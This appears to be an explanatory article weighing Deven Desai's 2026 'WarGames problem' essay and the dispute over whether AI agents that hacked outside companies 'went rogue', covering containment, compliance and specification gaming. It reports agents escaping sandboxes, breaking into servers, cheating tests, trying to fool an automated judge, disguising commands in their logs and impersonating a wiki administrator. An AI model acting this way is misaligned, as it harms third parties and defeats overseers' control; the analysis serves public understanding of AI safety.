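# The "WarGames problem" essay and the dispute over whether AI agents go rogue

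## The essay and the events it answers

In autumn 2026, Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the name "WarGames problem" to an old failure of computer programs. People set a program a goal without saying what it may not do to reach it, and the program does something they never wanted. The name comes from *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which an artificial intelligence plays a game that threatens to set off a real nuclear war. Desai used it in a short essay for general readers, after a summer in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside companies' computers. Much of the press wrote that the systems had "gone rogue." Desai thinks this description is wrong and misleads people about how much the companies could have done.

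The essay first appeared in the last days of September on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. It cites a news report from September 26, and newspapers were reprinting it by September 29. The Conway Daily Sun of New Hampshire printed Desai's essay as *The ‘War Games’ problem*, with the subtitle "Computer science has long understood what it takes to keep AI under control." On October 6, 2026, the popular-science site Mapping Ignorance republished it as *The ‘WarGames’ problem*, with a blunter subtitle, "AI agents don't go rogue." The subtitles make separate claims, one about what engineers know how to do and the other about a word, and a reader could accept either without the other.

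Desai begins by objecting to the word "rogue." Agents don't go rogue, Desai writes; "That's something only humans do." Desai's main objection is that talk of rogue agents, besides treating software as a person, creates the impression that the agents were beyond the control of the companies that made them, and that "there was little the companies could do about it." Desai disagrees, arguing that anyone who leaves the limits unspecified should expect software to try every available route to its goal.

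Desai's thesis is mainly a claim that the companies could have prevented the break-ins. If a driver parks on a hill and leaves the brake off, nobody accuses the car of rebelling when it rolls, but the driver could have prevented it. Desai can therefore accept that the agents behaved in ways the companies did not want and that the break-ins did harm.

Desai approaches the question as a lawyer, "Not a technologist by training," as Georgia Tech's notice *ML@GT Adds Six New Associate Directors to Leadership Team* put it. In an interview with Georgia Tech, Desai recalled starting out as a litigator when the commercial internet was new and having to understand the technology to handle new kinds of cases. Desai later held a fellowship at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and worked at Google as its first and only Academic Research Counsel, according to Georgia Tech's faculty profile,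 *Deven Desai*. Desai joined the university's business school in 2014 and now holds a named chair in business law there. Desai is also an associate director of the university's Machine Learning Center, and helps policymakers, legal scholars and technologists work together in that role.

Desai had also written about the subject already. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Desai and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the same center, considered what the law on human agents, such as a broker who buys for a client, can offer people who build software agents. They proposed borrowing the law's list of harms to avoid, but not its picture of an agent as somebody's representative, partly because that picture helps those who argue that software has achieved consciousness or soon will. One concern on their list was "preventing agents from taking rogue actions." So Desai had applied the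 word "rogue" to software a year earlier, apparently in the lawyer's sense of an agent that oversteps its authority. The 2026 essay targets a bigger story, in which software escapes its makers' control.

### Agents, sandboxes and tests of hacking

An AI agent is software built on the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it takes actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps towards a goal. According to The Week (2026), an agent has three things a chatbot lacks: "a goal, a set of tools and permission to act on its own." A chatbot only produces text, so someone who asks one for the cheapest flight to Delhi gets a list of options and still has to buy the ticket. An agent given the same request searches the sites, compares prices, fills in the card details and confirms the booking, without anyone approving each step.

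A language model only outputs text. In an AI agent, an ordinary program treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a web page or running code. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model outputs a final answer or somebody stops it. Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that people can build their own agents by giving a language model a set of instructions and access to tools such as web search.

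The damage an agent can do therefore depends a good deal on its tools. In 2023, according to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's Bing chatbot made a string of threats against the Australian academic Seth Lazar, including blackmail and hacking. Most people weren't too worried because the chatbot had no means of carrying them out, but a model connected to a browser and a command line does. Agents also increasingly fail by continuing to do something nobody wanted, whereas ordinary software tends to freeze or crash, according to Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies*.

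Developers who want to see what such a system can do usually run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. This is typically a simulated computer with its own files and either no internet connection or a tightly restricted one. The isolation can fail because it depends on software, which has flaws, and some of these agents are very good at finding them.

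The developers were running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, often run before release. In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, each problem gives the model a target that has a weakness and contains hidden text only a successful intruder could read. The model solves the problem by retrieving the text, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

Developers often turn safeguards down for such tests to measure how much a model could do for a criminal who got around its refusals or stole the model outright. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Companies train the models they sell to refuse requests for help with break-ins, and may add filters that block what the training misses, so a test with all the safeguards on would mostly measure how often the model refuses. OpenAI was running a test of this kind in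 July. Tuquero reports that the company reduced the guardrails on cybersecurity tasks for two models, one already public and the other an internal model that OpenAI described as "even more capable." With the guardrails reduced, containment depends mostly on the sandbox.

### The incidents and the word "rogue"

Desai names five sets of events. Apart from the first, the dates below are those of the news reports, not of the break-ins themselves.

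- July 2026: OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.
- September 9: Anthropic reported a fourth break-in by its Claude models, having disclosed three at the end of July.
- September 18: The New York Times reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in cybersecurity experiments.
- September 24 and 25: News outlets reported that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, some belonging to the US government.
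- September 26: Axios reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents.

The Axios figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. They described incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The count includes both failed and successful attempts, in testing and in the real world. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company tries to make its own model misbehave to find weaknesses. Most of the incidents so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

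The number is also large because companies run so many tests, hundreds of thousands or more. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments where the task couldn't be solved inside it. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, and it doesn't measure severity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a better guide to severity when he called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident the company had seen.

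Desai objects to the wording of an August 24 New York Times article, which described this attack as "A.I. bots going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack." Three days later, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reported on OpenAI's account of how the agents had coordinated beforehand.

Desai calls the Times's phrase representative of much news coverage, which seems fair. Times reporter Kate Conger had already used it in July (Conger, in *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*, as an Australian outlet titled the reprint). Conger attributed the description to OpenAI, though Tuquero quotes the company as using the word "unexpected." An Associated Press story, ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), had "rogue agent" in its full headline. In the summary of CBS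 News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), the model "went rogue" and hacked the firm "on its own." Mike Masnick had balked at the phrase before Desai did, putting "rogue" in scare quotes in Techdirt's *agents* section on August 5, six days after the first reports of Anthropic's break-ins.

It is harder to say whether the phrase leaves readers with the impression Desai describes. The articles were often less fatalistic than their headlines. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that the attack was stirring debate over stronger guardrails, which would have little point if nothing could be done. Tuquero reported that OpenAI had itself reduced the guardrails. In the headlines, "independently" and "on its own" correctly conveyed that no person was directing the attack step by step.

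People also mean different things by "rogue." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their original instructions. That definition is broad enough to cover a case from August, when a man had his AI assistant book a gym class. The agent booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and knocked another customer off a waiting list. Desai reserves the word for people, so Desai and Russell could agree about everything that happened at the gym and still disagree about whether the agent went rogue.

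### Three meanings of "control"

The word "control" causes more confusion than "rogue" does. Desai denies that the agents were beyond the companies' control, and whether Desai is right depends on which of three meanings "control" has. The flight-booking agent can illustrate all three.

Control over deployment is the power to decide whether an agent runs, on what task and with what access. A traveler has this control over the booking agent because they can choose not to give it a card number, or cancel the card later.

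Containment means using technical barriers to stop an agent from accessing what it should not, whatever it tries. If the traveler gives the agent a prepaid card with $300 on it, the agent cannot buy a $900 ticket, because the card issuer will decline the payment.

Compliance means that an agent keeps to the limits people have told or trained it to respect, even when it could break them. In this case, the traveler gives the agent an ordinary credit card and tells it to spend no more than $300. The card would cover the $900 ticket, so the limit holds only if the agent follows the instruction.

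Containment and compliance are easy to confuse because in both cases the traveler has "set a limit" of $300. Electronic Specifier's *AI hasn't gone rogue. It found the game we actually built*, an opinion piece in the trade press, argues more generally that "humans confuse instructions with constraints." The word "guardrails," used throughout the coverage, is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean a model's trained tendency to refuse, or a filter that blocks a request no matter what the model outputs.

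In July OpenAI had control over deployment. Its staff chose the test, the models and the reduced safeguards. Containment failed, because the agents got online from a sandbox that was not supposed to allow internet access. OpenAI had deliberately weakened part of the agents' compliance, and how far the rest failed depends on exactly what instructions they had. So the claim that the agents were "beyond the control" of the company is false for deployment, true for containment while the break-in lasted, and unsettled for compliance. Even with control over deployment, the power to switch an agent off is useful only to someone who knows it needs switching off. By Tuquero's account, Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took longer still to realize that its own agents were behind it.

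Desai's thesis is strongest on deployment. A developer that chooses the test, the safeguards and the sandbox cannot plausibly claim that there was little it could do. OpenAI used that kind of power again in September, when, Mills reports, it paused training on its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. It is much less clear that a developer can build a sandbox that a very capable agent can't escape, or train an agent to respect a limit reliably. The thesis needs at least one of these to be possible if companies are to keep running such agents and control them, since otherwise they can only control them by not running them.

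The people who spoke to Mills were divided on this. AI security researchers thought simple fixes would avoid some of what made the Hugging Face attack look so dangerous. Other executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all problematic behavior, because they would have to anticipate every route an agent might take. Both groups could accept Desai's sentence as it stands, since a company can do a good deal and still be unable to prevent everything, but they might well disagree about whether to run the next test.

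## The essay's argument: a goal without limits

Desai's argument begins with a general point about software and then applies it to the summer's break-ins. Taking the essay as Mapping Ignorance published it, together with the subtitle of the newspaper version, it has four premises:

1. An AI agent is software that pursues a fixed objective, meaning a goal somebody gave it in advance.
2. If people don't specify the limits of what software is allowed to do, it will pursue every possible option to achieve its goal.
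3. Computer scientists have recognized this behavior for decades.
4. They have also long understood what it takes to keep AI under control.

Desai concludes that the agents had not gone rogue when they hacked outside companies, and that their makers could have done a good deal about it. Desai calls the behavior in the second premise the "WarGames problem".

The third premise shows only that the companies should have foreseen trouble. Floridians can foresee hurricanes but can't stop them, though they can choose not to build on the beach. Likewise, the first three premises establish only that the companies had control over deployment. Desai needs the fourth to show that they could have run the same tests safely.

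The second premise is also ambiguous. The essay refers to what software is "allowed to do," while the summary attached to Desai's newspaper version refers to controlling "what it can and can't do." Desai's advice to specify limits could therefore mean giving software rules to follow or restricting what it is able to do.

### What happens in *WarGames*

The film opens with a drill. The US Air Force orders its missile crews to launch, without telling them the attack isn't real, and many refuse to turn their keys. Engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, decide that the people are the weak point. They take the crews out of the launch centers and give control to a computer called WOPR, which runs simulated nuclear wars all day and learns from them.

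David Lightman, a teenage hacker in Seattle, reaches WOPR by mistake while dialing numbers in search of a computer game company. He picks "Global Thermonuclear War" from its list of games and plays the Soviet side. WOPR's simulation appears on NORAD's screens as a real attack. David hangs up, but the machine keeps playing. When he later asks for its primary goal, it replies, "To win the game."

Desai and Riedl had already quoted that exchange in a footnote to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They say the machine's task is to protect the United States from a Russian nuclear attack, and that winning the game means striking first, regardless of the consequences. WOPR's builders wanted protection but gave it the goal of winning, and in most simulated wars nobody would have noticed the difference.

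Up to this point the film fits Desai's argument very well. WOPR has no grudge and no wish to be free. *Which games not to play* (Crick, 2026), an essay published a month before Desai's, describes a machine that faithfully pursues its objective but lacks the judgment to tell when the objective has become the problem.

The film's ending fits less well. WOPR doesn't have the launch codes, so it starts guessing them by brute force. The staff try and fail to log in and cancel the countdown. They decide against disconnecting the computer because that would launch every missile. David and Stephen Falken, the researcher who designed the program, then get WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR finds the last code, runs through all its plans for nuclear war, discovers that nobody wins any of them either, and gives up control of the missiles.

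WOPR stops because it learns that it can't achieve its goal, not because anyone adds a limit. By then it has found the missing codes, which were the only barrier in its way, and the staff's orders don't get through. Fortunately, nuclear war can't be won, but the same isn't true of hacking. An agent trying to pass a cybersecurity test may be able to get the answers by breaking into somebody's server, so understanding its situation better could make it more likely to break in.

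Desai could answer that the analogy concerns how the trouble began, and that NORAD should have set limits long before the last ten minutes. But Desai and Crick differ on which limits were missing. On Desai's account, WOPR needed a rule about what it could do to win. Crick thinks most of the film's argument is in the opening scene, where a person hesitates before an irreversible decision and the organization treats the hesitation as a defect to engineer away. For Crick, the hard question is what people should never have delegated to the machine at all, and the crews should have kept their keys. The two accounts are compatible, and both blame people rather than the computer. Still, the plot fits Crick's account better, because WOPR defeats the barrier it meets and could not have launched anything if a launch had still required two people in a bunker to turn their keys.

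### Choosing the highest score

For the phrase "fixed objective," Desai's essay links to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. According to the textbook, a rational agent selects whichever action it expects to do best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and what it already knows. In symbols:

a\* = argmax<sub>a ∈ A</sub> E[U | a]

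Here A is the set of actions open to the agent, U is the score, and E[U | a] is the average score the agent should expect if it takes action a. The "argmax" is the action with the highest expected score, written a\*. The formula has no term for what people would object to, so somebody has to write any objection into U or remove the offending action from A.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a test, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The expected score of each plan is then its probability of passing. Suppose also that the agent has three plans: honest work, which passes with probability 0.30; finding the answers online, with probability 0.55; and breaking into the server that holds the answers, with probability 0.90. These numbers are invented, and the chosen plan is in bold.

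| Plan | No limits | Break-in removed from A | Penalty of 0.5 on the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Finding answers online | 0.55 | **0.55** | **0.55** |
| Breaking into a server | **0.90** | unavailable | 0.40 |

With no limits, the agent breaks into the server. This is the WarGames problem in its purest form, and it needs no malice, only a comparison of three numbers. (Desai's phrase "all possible options" is a little loose here. The agent considers all the options and takes the best one.)

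Either limit prevents the break-in, but the agent then takes its next-best option and looks up the answers online, which the developer presumably didn't want either. Honest work ranks last among the original three options, so the agent will choose it only after the developer has prevented the other two.

The penalty fails more easily than the removal. It works only if it is bigger than the gap between the break-in and the runner-up, which is 0.35 here. A penalty of 0.3 would leave the break-in at 0.60, still ahead. A penalty of 0.5 would fail too if the developer made the test harder, so that searching online succeeded only 35% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, because the break-in would still be worth 0.40. And if the agent is penalized only when it is caught, which it expects to happen 40% of the time, a penalty of 0.5 averages only 0.2 and the break-in is worth 0.70.

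Removing the action avoids these weaknesses, provided that the agent really can't take it. The set A contains everything the agent can do, which may include actions the developer thinks are impossible. If a sandbox has an undiscovered flaw, the break-in is still in A, with a chance of success that depends on the flaw. In practice, removing an action therefore means containment, which works only as well as the barrier does. A penalty is closer to how training discourages certain behavior, so it belongs with compliance.

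The same arithmetic suggests why a problem computer scientists had long known about did so little damage until recently. If the agent were a poor hacker, with a 10% chance of getting into the server, it would never choose to try, and the developer could leave out the limit without noticing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting an AI's power to optimize to reduce the danger from badly specified objectives. The companies have instead been increasing that power, because customers pay for agents that can do more.

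The formula is best read as a description of the pressure on an agent that training rewards for succeeding at tasks. It isn't a literal description, because a model like Claude or Gemini has no line of code that lists its plans and scores them. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge number of documents. They then adjust it with examples of preferred responses, and after that with a second program that rates its outputs. The goal in a given task is usually a paragraph of English, which the model interprets based on all that training. So an agent may respect limits that weren't stated in the task, and may also disregard some that were. Later experiments examine how agents treat stated limits. The formula gives a reason to expect break-ins when break-ins work, but it can't be used to predict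 how often they will happen.

### A long record of warnings

The third premise, that the problem is old, is easy to support. In a 1960 article in *Science* on the consequences of automation, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned that if people use a machine they can't effectively interfere with once it is running, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. A wrong purpose is much less dangerous if somebody can stop the machine in time, but the staff at NORAD had built a machine they couldn't stop.

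Russell put the point more mathematically in 2014. When a system optimizes something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may strongly dislike the result. For example, a taxi told only to reach the airport as fast as possible has no reason to drive below its top speed.

In their article on agency law, Desai and Riedl use the textbook's example of a chess program. If the program can only see the board and move pieces, it will try to win by playing chess. But if it could reason broadly and act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent, make illegal moves while the opponent isn't looking, or take extra computing power. They write that such a machine is "correctly pursuing its objective," even though the programmer didn't want it to use those methods.

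Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as literally stated but in a way its author didn't intend. The chess version has since happened. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told language-model agents to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded where the pieces were, giving itself a winning position.

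In an older case, from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that a program collecting points would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more than human players typically did.

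The targets in that game were meant as a means of getting around the course, but the scoring made them an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about how small such a mistake can be and still mislead an agent. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at a stepping stone on the way, staying there forever earns more per step on average than collecting M once in a very long while, so the agent never goes for the goal.

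Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the most general treatment of an objective that leaves something out. They imagine a person who cares about a number of attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so that state couldn't be final.

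The paper uses the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective.

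As an invented example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none of them can fall below zero. The total is 18. As the system raises revenue and engagement evenly, the total at first improves, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But nothing makes the system stop there, and it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start. A designer who checked early would have seen an improvement and might well have been satisfied.

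Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a final state at the minimum needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Roughly, optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off if limited gains elsewhere can't make up for boundless losses in any one attribute, and if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. But the theorem is about a robot that optimizes indefinitely. An agent that has a few hours to pass a test may stop long before it has used up everything its objective omits.

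### Whether limits are easier to write than goals

All of this supports Desai's claim that the problem is old, but much of it describes the problem without showing how to solve it. The fourth premise requires computer scientists to know how to solve it, and Russell, whose textbook Desai cites, thinks the usual way of building AI is itself the problem.

Russell and Norvig call that approach the standard model: people supply a complete objective and the machine optimizes it. Russell doubts that people can write a complete objective for any machine operating in the real world. In an article that the NZ Herald reprinted from the *Financial Times*, he imagines a household robot that has to make dinner for the children. It finds the fridge empty, works out the family cat's nutritional value, and cooks the cat. The parents could add a rule about cats, but they would need to add many more rules.

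Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what they are. Because of that uncertainty, it would check in with people instead of blindly following one objective. In the example of the agent with the test, we can assume for simplicity that the developer doesn't mind it finding answers online. The agent doesn't know how the developer would feel about the break-in. It thinks there's an even chance that the developer would accept it, which would make the break-in worth 0.90, and an even chance that the developer would be appalled, which would make it worth −1. The average is −0.05, so the agent won't break in on its own initiative.

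But the agent can do better than searching online if it asks the developer first. If the developer approves, the agent breaks in and gets 0.90. If not, it uses the online answers and gets 0.55. Asking therefore averages 0.725, minus a penalty for the interruption, and the agent will ask as long as that penalty is below 0.175. The agent's uncertainty leads it to ask, so nobody has to write a rule about servers.

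Russell's proposal works only if the agent has the right amount of uncertainty. Suppose the agent becomes 95% sure that the developer wouldn't mind. Breaking in without asking is now worth about 0.81, and asking is worth about 0.88 before subtracting 0.1 for the interruption, so the agent breaks in. If it was wrong about the developer, it does damage that its own calculation supported. The proposal also has deeper difficulties, several of which appear in the same article. People disagree about what they want, they change their minds after getting it, and a machine may be able to manipulate their preferences. The proposal is a research program, so it can hardly be what computer science has "long understood."

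Desai's reply, which is a good one, is that setting limits is easier than describing everything people value. Someone who hires a house-sitter can't write down all their feelings about the house, but they can lock the study. Similarly, a company can keep an agent out of other people's servers without a theory of human happiness. In the film, a rule against launching real missiles would have been short. If Desai's fourth premise means only that engineers know how to bar particular actions, it's much more plausible than a claim that they know how to specify complete goals.

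I think that's the best case for the essay, but two things weaken it.

First, a list of prohibitions can be incomplete too. Riedl and Desai made this point about limits as well as goals in 2025, when they wrote that for a sufficiently complex AI in a sufficiently complex environment, it is "impractical, if not impossible," to list all acceptable behaviors or all constraints.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model supports the same conclusion. In the model, barring an action amounts to raising the minimum level to which the robot can push something people care about. This protects that one thing, but under the conditions of their second theorem, a single unmentioned attribute with a low enough minimum is sufficient for disaster, however well the designer has protected the rest. For example, a company that forbids break-ins but forgets to forbid tricking an employee into handing over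 a password is still unprotected against the trick.

A designer can avoid this problem by forbidding everything by default and permitting a short list of actions. A sandbox with no internet connection protects every outside server, including those its designer has never heard of. Desai and Riedl use a related idea when they rely on software interfaces, which accept only certain requests from an agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies that don't require a complete list. A designer can discourage the robot from changing the rest of the world, or a person can regularly revise the objective based on the results. The second remedy assumes that somebody is watching and can step in before the robot does much harm, which was also Wiener's condition.

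The other weakness is that somebody has to enforce the limit. An instruction such as "Don't break into other companies' computers" is easy to write, but it works only if the agent complies. Training makes models better at inferring what a request leaves out, so in 2025 Riedl and Desai thought it "increasingly unlikely" that an agent with a harmless objective would find and carry out a plan that overtly harmed anyone. A year later, agents with the objective of passing a test did roughly that. The prediction was about models with their training intact, and OpenAI had reduced the guardrails beforehand, so the attack doesn't refute it. But the attack does make it harder to argue that nobody should have been surprised.

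*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by Desai and Riedl, treats the laboratory as a place where a badly specified objective does little harm, because researchers can run the agent in a sandbox, see what goes wrong and try again. The sandbox is supposed to make it matter less whether the agent complies. The Hugging Face attack began in a sandbox that was not supposed to allow internet access. By setting that limit, OpenAI had already followed part of Desai's advice, whatever else it left unspecified. The agents got past the limit, much as WOPR got past the missing launch codes.

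## Other readings of the same events

Many people disliked the word "rogue" as much as Desai did, but they didn't all share Desai's confidence that computer scientists know how to keep agents under control. One of them thinks companies should stop running agents of this kind. By contrast, some researchers and campaigners take the same events as evidence that developers can't reliably control their agents, whatever word the newspapers use.

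### Four objections to "rogue"

Higgins (2026), a journalist, comes closest to Desai in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. Higgins takes "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited, and argues that software can't act independently and that OpenAI doesn't appear to have prohibited the hacking. The agents that got into Australian and US government databases had fairly dull research tasks. When they couldn't collect the data in the normal way, they turned to hacking because nobody had ruled it out.

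Higgins thinks the problem is easy to fix by telling the agents to find the information without accessing private servers. Because OpenAI didn't do this, Higgins suspects the company wanted to see whether the agents would access them. In Higgins's view, talk of rogue agents then "lets companies like OpenAI off the hook." This is a harsher charge than Desai's because it suggests the companies may have partly wanted what happened. Higgins still sees a danger, since agents without proper restrictions will use whatever means are available, and wants politicians to regulate the companies.

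Higgins has little evidence that the prohibition was missing. He relies mainly on a post in which Altman said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' use of internet access during training and evaluation. We can infer from the post that the agents got online, but not what instructions they had. Ramy Rahman, a security engineer whom Higgins quotes, says that giving an AI the right amount of privilege is "extremely difficult," so the problem doesn't seem to have an easy solution.

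The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the companies just as firmly, but for a different reason. His *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* responds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had written of "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. Newport thinks this language implies a single sentient being with malicious intent, when there is only an ordinary program running a language model over and over. He calls this a prompt loop, and thinks that after thousands of rounds the original goal may be as garbled as a message in a game of telephone.

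If that's right, Desai's advice wouldn't help much where the limits are instructions, because even limits stated at the start are part of the message and could get garbled along with the goal. So Newport wants companies to stop these experiments, and regulators to put strong constraints on prompt loops and hold companies responsible for the damage. In an earlier post, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport called it "spectacularly negligent" to let an agent with hacking tools run for days unmonitored. That post also gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Tesla's self-driving system as examples of safer ways to build AI.

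The telephone comparison doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack very well. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same aim, passing the test, and garbled goals would more likely have sent them in different directions. Newport had also assumed the swarm was a few loops that handed out subtasks, which is how coding agents usually work. On September 1 Newport added a correction, because the outside investigators' report implied that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops. One reader also objected to the remedy, arguing that having a person approve every request doesn't scale and that systems like AlphaFold aren't transforming software development.

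Newport's complaint about supervision still holds despite all this, and it has support from people who don't object to agents themselves. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, make a more philosophical objection, that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. The fear they describe is of a machine that pursues a harmless request so single-mindedly that it resorts to deception or blackmail. Chess engines are that literal, but they only face legal chess positions. A machine that acts in the real world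 has to handle situations its builders didn't anticipate, which includes noticing when a plan has become absurd. So, they conclude, a machine with truly general intelligence would stop and question the command.

On this view, language models are "plot extenders." They continue whatever story the text has begun, and they can't recognize that the story is absurd and abandon it. Behavior that looks like rebellion shows the limits of their competence. Archer and Suhendra still see a risk from thoughtlessness, because a system can take a bad plan a long way without ever questioning it.

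The claimed contradiction depends on the word "general." A system doesn't need general intelligence in this demanding sense to break into a hospital. It needs to be good at hacking and bad at considering whether it should, which is more or less how Archer and Suhendra describe today's models. They have shown at most that such a system shouldn't be called generally intelligent.

There's also some evidence about which "plot" the agents were extending. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel suggested that a prompt about hacking had primed the models for crime. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had found no particular evidence for this. OpenAI had described another agent that broke out and cheated on a biology task that was impossible because a required tool was missing or broken. It seems much clearer to Cotra that the tasks' being impossible played a part than that their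 subject did. But nobody outside OpenAI could run the experiment that would settle the question, because the company had shut down the main model involved.

Glyn Moody has the least quarrel with the alarm itself. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Moody dismisses the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning a description of something nonhuman as if it were a person, and as clickbait. But the rest of the headline reports that increasingly concerned researchers want AI development to slow down, and Moody takes them seriously. Moody's account of the cause is that agents evaded their sandboxes and did things nobody had authorized. (This isn't true of every case Moody lists. At the UK's AI Security Institute the agents didn't break out, Scientific American reported, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.)

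One detail that worries Moody is that agents "impersonated humans." They posed as the administrator of a German wiki by using a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e." "Impersonate" also describes something people do, so Moody can't be objecting to every use of such verbs for agents.

### What human words add

Some critics of the word "rogue" worry mainly that it shifts blame away from people. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and said that calling this going rogue risks obscuring the human decisions behind it. Higgins makes the same criticism of an OpenAI post that said its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have."

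The worry is reasonable, but the grammatical subject of a sentence doesn't settle who is responsible. "The dog bit the postman" makes the dog the subject without implying that the owner is innocent. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. Within a day this small program had copied itself onto about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. People could describe the worm as spreading out of control and still blame Morris.

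Other critics worry that describing software in human terms implies it has a mind. Newport makes this case most carefully, by challenging the evidence. OpenAI published extracts from its agents' chains of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. In one, an agent called what was happening "clearly infrastructure hacking" and added, "We should not." Newport has two objections to reading this as a guilty conscience. First, studies have found that such text sometimes gives plausible reasoning unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Second, models have learned from many stories about AI running amok, and they tend to reproduce them when a prompt mentions that they're an AI.

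Newport is right that the extracts are poor evidence of sentience. But people can usefully talk about an agent's beliefs and goals without assuming it's conscious. One of Newport's readers made this point and cited the "intentional stance," the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, according to Cotra in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. They then spent five more days trying to fool an automated judge, because a paper about the test had said that one would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents therefore spent those five days because of what they had read, or in ordinary language what they believed, and not because of the real scoring rules. Some agents also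 took steps that make sense only on that belief, such as disguising commands in their own logs, so the explanation doesn't rest only on their chains of thought.

Human descriptions of an agent's behavior can still imply more than the evidence supports. Cotra says that one agent "chickened out" of an experiment that might have helped the others at the expense of its own score. In its text, the agent compared its confidence that the existing cheat was good enough (more than 90%) with the risk of sabotage (more than 10%). "Chickened out" implies that the agent was afraid, but this comparison is not evidence of fear.

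Treating software as human can also make people too relaxed. Patel had been skeptical of stories about AI misbehaving in tests, because it seemed silly to commit a felony over a test score. That reasoning assumes a human sense of proportion, which a model may not have after training has repeatedly rewarded it for scoring well. Patel and Cotra also think developers could make agents far more cooperative with one another than people are. Copies of one model with similar prompts are also likely to react alike, so a company can't count on one copy to report the others, as it might count on an employee to report colleagues.

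### The case that developers are losing control

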